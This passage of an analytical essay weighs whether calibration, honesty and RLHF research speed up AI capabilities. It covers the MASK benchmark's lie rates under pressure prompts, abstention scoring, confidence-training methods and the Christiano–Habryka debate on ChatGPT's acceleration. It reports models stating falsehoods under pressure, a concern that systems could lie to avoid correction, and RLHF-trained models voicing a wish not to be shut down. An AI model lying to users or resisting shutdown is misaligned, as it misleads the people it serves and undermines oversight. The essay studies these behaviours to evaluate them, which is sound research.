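
The model in the second row has a much better Brier score than the one in the first, although its calibration is worse. A company could therefore train a more accurate model, leave it overconfident and report a large improvement in "calibration". The Brier score does penalise serious overconfidence, as the third row shows, but large differences in accuracy can easily hide the penalty.

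Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, because accuracy then stays the same. They recommend root-mean-square calibration error for comparing different models.

The same formula shows that this measure also has a weakness. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and always states 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. A second model is also right on 70% of questions overall, but it states 90% confidence on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and is right 90% and 50% of the time respectively. Its calibration error is also zero, yet it is far more useful. Only the refinement term distinguishes the two models, at 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

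Refinement therefore includes both accuracy and *discrimination*, a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Removing refinement from a measure makes it less sensitive to general capability, but also removes much of what people want from a model that signals when it may be wrong.

### Testing honesty under pressure

To test honesty, researchers need to know what a model believes as well as what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. The paper leaves open whether models believe things in the way people do.

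MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that researchers can check whether developers have trained their models on the public ones. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, and testing a model on it takes three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
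2. The model answers neutral questions about the same fact. Researchers ask directly three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the model's belief is a lie. A belief that contradicts the known answer is inaccurate.

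MASK measures the accuracy of a model's beliefs, so a model that knows the truth but lies gets full marks for accuracy and none for honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure prompt. Some ask a model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, produce disinformation or stand by a falsehood it has already told. Others put it in a situation that encourages it to deny a well-known fact, or give it private facts and a reason to tell the user something else.

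Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the leading ones, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. None of them was clearly honest on more than 46%, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about the models people use now.

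Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This is the strongest evidence that a model can be more accurate without being more honest. It also suggests that companies can't rely on larger models to fix dishonesty, although larger models might be enough to answer the questions in TruthfulQA correctly.

The negative correlation may exaggerate the problem. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples on which a model lies, and a model can't lie on an example where it has no consistent belief. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more chances to lie. For example, a smaller model that has a belief on 40 of 100 examples and lies on 20 scores 80% for honesty. A larger model that has a belief on 90 and lies on 36 scores only 64%, even though it lies on a smaller share of the examples where it has a belief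 (40% against 50%).

MASK's score also rewards evasion, as refusal benchmarks do, because a model that refused every pressure prompt would get 100%. MASK doesn't cover deception by omission, such as a sales pitch that leaves out a product's main fault.

The benchmark also has measurement error. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated process on 86.4%. They also had GPT-4o drop its role after answering and asked it whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases labelled as clearly honest or clearly a lie. The benchmark therefore detects something real, but a difference of a point or two between models means very little.

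The most important limit of MASK is that in most of its examples, a user or an assigned role encourages the lie. Hendrycks and Mazeika are most worried about a system that lies for its own purposes, perhaps to prevent people from correcting it. A model that refuses to write a false press release might still lie for its own purposes, and one that writes whatever its user asks might have no plans of its own to hide.

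Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also tried two ways to make models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for the larger Llama-2-13B. The second method was additional training that moved the models' internal activity towards the pattern they show when told to be honest. It raised the score by 6.6 points for the 7B model and 13.1 points for the 13B model.

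The gain from the instruction is almost certainly differential, because a sentence asking for honesty doesn't teach a model anything about the world. The gain from training probably is too, but training changes the model, so it would help to compare its scores on ordinary tasks before and after. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, and both results come from small, old models. Companies might also hesitate to use stronger methods if some of their customers want the false press release.

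### Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know"

When a model guesses because it is unsure, its answers are a poor guide to what it knows, though it isn't necessarily lying. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucinations traces such guesses to facts in the training data that follow no pattern from which a model could work them out, such as birthdays. The theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

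Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit.

Suppose two models have the knowledge to answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on a quarter of the other 40. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, scores 70 and gives 30 false answers. The second model ranks higher on accuracy even though both have the same knowledge.

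OpenAI proposes stating a confidence target in the test's instructions. With a target *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

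This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*, so a model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target. With a target of 50%, the model that admits ignorance still scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 70 − 30 = 40.

The proposal concerns how to score models and doesn't by itself make them more capable. It also shows how a capability test can mislead, because a model that learned to admit ignorance would seem to have lost 10 points of capability on an ordinary test, although its knowledge hadn't changed. Researchers who want to measure the side effects of such training should therefore also test the model with an instruction to answer every question.

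*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. But OpenAI argues that a system with a list of known answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use to most people, so the practical question is how many good answers a model must give up to avoid the bad ones.

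*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a model trained with OpenAI's scoring rule as the reward. Each question came with a different confidence target, so that users could later choose how cautious the model should be. An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved much the same whatever target it received.

He and colleagues trace the failure to the training algorithm, which generates several answers to a question and adjusts each reward relative to the others. Suppose half the answers are right and half wrong. With a target of 50%, right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. With a target of 90%, they earn 1 and −9. The algorithm then subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into 1 and −1 and removes the difference in penalty.

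They removed the division, which restored the difference but let the questions with the highest targets dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards for those questions. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor doesn't change when answering is better than not answering.

The new method, RLEC, worked much better. Raising the target from 10% to 90% led a 4-billion-parameter model to decline about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. These figures are averages over eight benchmarks, and the table converts them into approximate results for 100 questions.

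| Confidence target | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

The more cautious setting avoids about 16 wrong answers but loses about 14 right ones. That is worthwhile for someone asking about a drug interaction, but not for someone playing a quiz. The model also falls short of its target. A user who asks for 90% reliability gets 81%, and so would trust the answers too much if they took the target literally.

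He and colleagues report that RLEC "largely preserves" general capabilities compared with ordinary training that rewards only right answers. RLEC therefore probably improves safety more than capability, at least relative to that training, since the same model makes fewer errors by answering fewer questions. The lost answers are an alignment tax, which users can adjust. A company that wanted to top an ordinary leaderboard would set the target to zero.

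Other researchers are applying similar ideas to systems that answer from documents. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains a model to decline when it is uncertain, and measures confidence by the average probability the model assigns to the pieces of its response. The model therefore doesn't have to state its own confidence, but it can still assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

### Training a model to state its confidence

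A model can also answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. Pretrained models are often good at this on multiple-choice questions, but later training tends to make them worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In the 2024 study, Ren and colleagues found that root-mean-square calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Some calibration research therefore restores calibration that models lost during the training that made them useful.

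Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training gives a reasoning model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their method, RLCR, asks for a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (*q* − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

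A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence gets −0.01. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers it knew to be wrong with zero confidence, but its reward would be only 0. A model that is right with probability *p*, and states *p* as its confidence, gets an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so its expected reward is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

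That formula also rewards accuracy at every step, so RLCR isn't purely calibration training. Whether its gain is differential depends on what it is compared with. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters and trained it either on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs or on maths problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

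| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error on the trained task | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** | | | | |
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Maths** | | | | |
| No further training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
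| Reward for right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| RLCR after learning from examples | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR raised accuracy on factual questions by more than 22 points over the untrained model, a large gain in capability. But a developer would have got that gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR greatly reduced calibration error and changed accuracy by only −1.6 to +2.3 points. These changes in accuracy have no consistent direction, so the gain in calibration looks differential.

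Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues trained the model in the last row on 500 examples in which another model analysed how uncertain an answer was. It became the best calibrated of the maths models, but its accuracy on other tasks was 8.7 points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra training erased some of what the model had learned. Few companies would accept this alignment tax, but a researcher who reported only calibration would call this the best result.

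RLCR also takes more compute to run. On the factual questions, the model wrote an average of 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 after ordinary training, because it analysed its own uncertainty. When told to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09, still far below 0.37.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a second one to judge its answers. In the same experiments, the second model reduced calibration error to 0.07 on the factual questions and 0.24 on other tasks. This method satisfies the strict rule almost automatically because it doesn't change the first model's answers, but the developer has to run two large models.

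### Whether calibration makes agents more capable

The accuracy figures so far are based on one answer per question. Damani and colleagues also had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This produced more accurate final answers than a majority vote. For example, if two attempts give the same answer with 20% confidence each and a third gives a different answer with 70%, a majority vote chooses the first answer, but a weighted vote chooses the second because 70% outweighs the combined 40%. Better confidence estimates thus improved accuracy without further training.

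The improvement comes from discrimination, which Damani and colleagues measured as the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On the factual questions this was 50% after ordinary training, no better than chance, and 69% after RLCR. Calibration alone wouldn't help, because a model that stated 60% confidence for every answer could be perfectly calibrated and still give every vote equal weight.

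The same ability would help an AI agent at work. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 80 of them correctly, and a person has time to check and correct 20. If the agent states 80% confidence for every task, the person can only choose at random and will find about 4 of the 20 errors, leaving about 84 tasks correct. A second agent also completes 80 correctly, but it marks 20 tasks as doubtful, and these include 15 of its errors. Correcting those brings the total to 95. Both agents can be perfectly calibrated, but a company would pay more for the second and trust it with more work.

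So calibration research can have a capabilities externality that tests of single answers won't detect. Root-mean-square calibration error, the measure Ren and colleagues recommend, won't detect it either, because it leaves out discrimination. Methods developed to reduce this error could therefore make agents more capable, even though the error has a low correlation with accuracy.

The effect of calibration training on risk depends partly on what an agent does when its confidence is low. If it refers those cases to a person, people oversee the decisions that most need oversight. If it uses low confidence as a signal to search again or try another plan, the same training has made it more autonomous, because it can work for longer without anyone watching. Researchers could measure these effects by giving an agent a long task before and after calibration training, with and without a person to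 consult.

Honesty research seems less likely than accuracy or calibration research to make models more capable, because a model doesn't need new knowledge or better judgement to stop saying things it believes are false. But AI agents increasingly work in groups, and honesty may make those groups more capable, because an agent that admits a failed step is as useful to another agent as to a human supervisor.

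## How much training on human feedback sped up AI progress

Most side effects of calibration and honesty training are still to come, but companies have been selling models trained with RLHF for years. An alignment team at OpenAI adapted the method to language models, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into AI. Estimates of how much sooner this will bring advanced AI range from a few days to about four months, and the people who made them said they were guessing.

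### How the method works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. **Imitation.** A team of 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparison.** Contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which response people would prefer.
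3. **Reinforcement.** The main model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the main model so that it would give high-scoring answers more often.

A reward model usually gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how people will choose:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

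If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A 1-point lead makes it 73%, and a 2-point lead makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible.

The third step needs no new human judgements, because the reward model replaces the contractors. People can also often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. The argument about how much RLHF sped up AI is largely about how much the second and third steps add to the first.

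Researchers began by applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Christiano tried the method on a language model that year, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving completed OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after building a lot of software for working with large models. Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and Ryan Lowe led the work of putting it into products. Safety researchers thus did much of the engineering that made RLHF commercially useful, as well as the early science.

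### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

| Property | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
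|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | About twice as often |
| Invented information when working from a given text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Toxic output when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% less |
| Social bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |
| Reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and French-English translation | Worse on several standard tests |

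Ouyang and colleagues called the losses in the last row an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, which was to predict ordinary text, into the third step. Raters liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without this mix.

*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon after the InstructGPT study came out, predicted that it would be very important. It recommended the study even to people who cared only about capabilities, because InstructGPT gave "equal performance" with about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. That overstates the result. Raters judged responses to the kind of prompts OpenAI's customers sent, and nearly half of those asked the model to write something. A small model that follows the prompt can be rated above a large one that doesn't, even if the large one has much more knowledge. GPT-3, for example, could already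 answer questions about code, but it needed more careful prompting.

RLHF therefore mostly made existing abilities easier to use. A researcher who followed the measurement procedure that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would have found that InstructGPT had small losses on standard tests and reported no capabilities externality, even though the new model was far more useful to customers. The x-risk sheet is more likely to catch this kind of gain because one of its tick boxes mentions helpfulness. Assessing whether RLHF sped up AI progress requires looking at users and investment as well as test scores.

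### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano wrote that the method was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which he considered nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

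Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at software developers, but it had trained ChatGPT to converse with the public and made it very easy to try. The underlying model was also stronger than GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed the progress between the two. He expected that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

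Some evidence comes from two models that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. One user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another attributed the improvement to a longer memory for the conversation, which RLHF probably didn't provide.

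In a more direct comparison from the InstructGPT study, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model that had gone through only the imitation step. That is a larger difference than "nearly as well" suggests. But the imitation model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company that didn't know about RLHF would presumably have paid for more and better examples.

An average preference may also miss what matters most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent terrible ones. Habryka agreed that earlier chatbots had failed largely because their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things.

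Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, seemed to support Habryka's view. It came out in February 2023 and soon became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Bing showed what a company could achieve with the next best method, and the result wasn't commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot, both trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka was sceptical and suggested a bet.

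Bing is weak evidence for either side. Outsiders could only guess how Microsoft trained it, and it could search the web, where users deliberately planted pages to provoke it. But Branwen was right that accuracy on ordinary test questions is little evidence of how well a chatbot will resist thousands of people trying to make it misbehave. Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models is not very informative on that point.

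### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka based his $10 billion estimate on several others. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that.

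One commenter thought the totals were too high and guessed that the big technology companies were spending around $50 billion combined. If four of them each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI. A smaller total would make a fixed $10 billion a larger share of AI investment, but it would also weaken Habryka's case for the $10 billion figure, because he had defended it as a share of the total.

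Christiano first objected that estimates like this add up to too much credit, because someone could make an equally good case for the invention of the Transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI, or Google's early decision not to build larger language models. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because the variances of independent effects add. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²), so an effect of that size is less extraordinary than it first sounds.

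Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated the speedup at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, and so would speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. He also expected the first increase in investment to lead to others, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

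| Step in the argument | Habryka | Christiano | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Accepts the range for the argument | Guess |
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion, later raised by half | Probably accepts $10 billion | Guess |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought AGI forward | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks | Guess |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | At least half | Small, with no figure given | Imperfect comparisons of models |

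The last two rows together give an estimate of how far RLHF brought AGI forward through ChatGPT. Habryka's figures, with a share of exactly half, imply 4 to 8 weeks. If we assume a share of 20% for Christiano, his figures imply between one and six days. This roughly fits another of his guesses, that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

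Both men considered race dynamics a separate harm. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the companies then in the lead and would make AI harder to regulate. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that startling products could increase public support for regulation. Who joined the race may matter more than a few weeks of acceleration, but nobody in the discussion tried to quantify this.

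### Credit and blame when others would have followed

Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have, because he was then responsible for its effect on capabilities. Habryka recalled people defending their work on RLHF in earlier conversations by saying that it probably wouldn't happen otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with the excuse that others would have done it anyway.

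Christiano answered that most research only makes something happen sooner or in a different way. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models couldn't have sped up AI either, since somebody would have done it eventually. And if RLHF did have a negative effect, one would still have to weigh it against the benefit.

If a safety team develops a method one year before anyone else would have, it deserves credit for one year of safety benefits and blame for one year of added capabilities.

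Developing RLHF earlier doesn't necessarily bring chatbots forward by the same amount. In one hypothetical case, OpenAI's safety researchers have RLHF working in 2019, language models become good enough for a popular chatbot in 2022, and a commercial team would otherwise have developed RLHF just in time for that. The chatbot appears in 2022 either way, but the safety researchers get three extra years to study the method's flaws. If the commercial team would instead have needed until 2023, the early work brings the chatbot forward by a year. Christiano believed the first case was closer to the truth, because his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and others would have taken it up once it did.

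The three extra years are worth much less if researchers couldn't use them, and Christiano himself says that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF needed models stronger than GPT-3. His best defence against the charge of speeding up AI therefore depends on years in which the safety benefit was smaller than he had hoped.

It is hard to know when a commercial team would have developed RLHF on its own. Christiano noted that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help. Habryka gave this little weight, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano or his colleagues. That test is reasonable, but by early 2023 RLHF's success at OpenAI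 was public, so any new team could have been copying it.

Blame is also hard to divide. ChatGPT needed a strong underlying model, a way to control its behavior, a simple interface and a company willing to let everyone use it. If losing any one of these would have made it fail, each was necessary for the whole $10 billion, and adding up their separate effects counts that amount four times, giving $40 billion. A safety researcher can fairly ask what would have changed without RLHF, but the answer isn't a share of the total blame, and it doesn't reduce the responsibility of whoever decided to release ChatGPT.

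It is also wrong to count the rest of the technology against safety research. The commenter who posed the dilemma had thought that GPT models also began as an alignment strategy. Christiano pointed out that language researchers at Google invented the Transformer, and that Alec Radford introduced the pretraining method behind GPT at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The commenter looked into it and agreed.

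Some people in these discussions thought safety researchers should have left RLHF to capabilities researchers, who needed it for their products anyway, and worked on problems it was unlikely to solve. Others replied that safety researchers would pursue versions that companies wouldn't bother with, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. Dividing the work this way seems sensible now that every large developer can train on human feedback. It would have been harder in 2017, when most researchers thought the method was impractical.

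The size of the safety benefit is disputed. Some critics thought RLHF made models more dangerous by pushing them away from ordinary human writing and towards characters that pursue goals. They cited Anthropic research in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down. Another commenter pointed out that the same research found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. Christiano added that most of the changes critics complained about came from supervised fine-tuning.

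Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escapes their control, and that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer. If he is right, a method that makes AI systems follow instructions does little to reduce that danger, and speeding up AI progress by even a few days could outweigh the method's benefits.

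### Process supervision

In 2023 OpenAI published another method with both a safety rationale and a capability gain. A reward model for mathematics can learn from *outcome supervision*, which marks only the final answer, or from *process supervision*, which marks each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave several reasons to prefer process supervision. It shows exactly where a solution goes wrong, which makes training more effective, and it is easier for people to interpret. It also rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people approve of, whereas outcome supervision can give full marks to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

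Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Their reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a 98% chance for each step scores about 82%, but if one step has a 50% chance instead, the score falls to about 42%. To test the reward model, they had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem, took the one the reward model scored highest, and checked its final answer.

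The process-supervised model picked a correct solution to 78% of the problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it got 73% right, compared with 64% for outcome supervision and 61% for taking the most common answer. The large models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on small models with identical data. Process supervision again did better, whatever the amount of data.

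These experiments measured a capability, not the safety advantages that were reasons to expect the method to be good. Counting correct final answers can't show whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sounder, because a correct answer reached by luck scores the same as one reached by sound reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence that process supervision has a negative alignment tax in mathematics, at least if one sets aside the cost of the labels, but much weaker evidence of differential safety progress.

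Capabilities researchers took up the idea quickly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among the ways to get more out of an existing model, and estimates that it improves on outcome supervision by about 8%. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) starts from OpenAI's result but points out that a model that judges whether the steps so far are correct may not predict whether an unfinished solution will lead to a correct answer. It therefore uses outcomes to train a model to predict this. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses rewards for individual steps in reinforcement learning because a single reward at the end might not be enough for complex problems.

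The influence is easier to trace here than from induction heads to H3, because the earlier and later researchers both wanted to make models better at mathematics. It still doesn't show how much time anyone saved. DeepSeek's researchers followed a different team's version of process supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had compared process supervision with outcome supervision in 2022, before OpenAI did. They found little difference in final performance on primary-school mathematics. OpenAI then showed that process supervision improved results on harder problems, with a stronger model and far more feedback, which is the sort of result that persuades a company to spend money on a method.

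Citation counts have the same limitation. They can show that capabilities researchers read safety papers, but a researcher may cite a paper out of courtesy, or build on an idea so familiar that nobody cites its source any more.

### Human feedback after ChatGPT

RLHF spread well beyond OpenAI. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* says it had become the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models. Researchers soon found simpler ways to use the same kind of data. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), direct preference optimisation trains the main model on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model, and a later method requires only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response.

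These substitutes somewhat support Christiano's view that others would have found a way to train on human preferences. He had said that if companies didn't adopt RLHF, it would most likely be because cruder methods worked just as well. But the substitutes came after RLHF had shown that training on preferences was worthwhile, so they are stronger evidence of how many methods could work than of when anyone would otherwise have tried one.

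Reinforcement learning has since moved towards rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Most of the gains come from models learning to use longer chains of reasoning well. This training needs no human comparisons and usually rewards outcomes rather than reasoning steps, so RLHF and process supervision contributed little to it directly. The indirect contribution could be larger, because the teams that developed RLHF at OpenAI also worked out how to run reinforcement learning on large language models. None of the 2023 estimates included this effect, because the argument was about a chatbot and the money it attracted.

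## Whether faster capability progress leaves less safety work done

Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI are in days or weeks. Weighing a few weeks of speedup against a method's safety benefits requires knowing how much harm the speedup does. The main worry is that researchers will have done less safety work by the time dangerous systems arrive.

### What two weeks might cost

Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that a project brings dangerous systems two weeks closer, which is within the range Christiano gave for ChatGPT. The field then loses two weeks of everyone's work:

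1,000 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 38 researcher-years

The project has to be worth more than that to be a net gain. If five people spent a year on it, each would have to achieve nearly eight times as much as an average safety researcher.

An estimate of 1,000 people working on AI safety is roughly right. A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. It probably missed many academics, and it included some people who spend much of their time on other things.

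The result depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Researcher-years lost in two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 38 |
| 600 people, counting only technical research | 23 |
| 1,000 people now, 21% growth a year, dangerous systems five years away | 100 |
| 1,000 people, with ten months of safety progress lost per month of acceleration (Christiano's guess) | 385 |

The third row uses the technical field's recent growth rate. Growth matters because an acceleration removes the last two weeks before dangerous systems arrive, when the field may be much larger. Researchers may also get more done in those weeks than they could today, because they will have better tools and models that more closely resemble the dangerous ones. If their work is then worth three times as much, the loss triples.

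Some safety work can't start until a sufficiently capable model exists. Suppose researchers need a model that is due in 24 months, and dangerous systems are due in 36. A project that speeds up AI now might bring both dates forward by two weeks. Researchers would still have 12 months with the model, and would lose only two weeks of less useful work beforehand. If the project sped up AI after month 24 instead, researchers would lose two weeks of those 12 months. The same acceleration therefore probably does more harm the later it happens.

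### Less time with each model

People who favour rapid development argue that safety researchers need more capable AI systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing down would delay safety progress too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that haste reduces safety progress at every level of capability. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models. A thousand people who would have spent a year with a model then spend six months with it, which is 500 researcher-years instead of 1,000. This is a good reply because even if better models make each month more productive, researchers still have fewer months with each model.

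This argument assumes that a race doesn't bring in more safety researchers. If the field doubled in size when the pace of progress doubled, it would put as much work into each generation of AI as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect companies in a race to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities research. But the safety field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while AI was advancing quickly and attracting much more public attention. The acceleration may have drawn in enough new safety researchers to make up for some of the lost time.

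Racing can also make finished safety research less useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities help if a developer can respond to a bad result by stopping, and many methods for controlling AI systems work only up to a certain level of capability. Both help much less if competition keeps the developer from stopping. The researcher-years calculation omits this effect, as well as the time that legislators and other institutions need to respond, which better models may not shorten by much.

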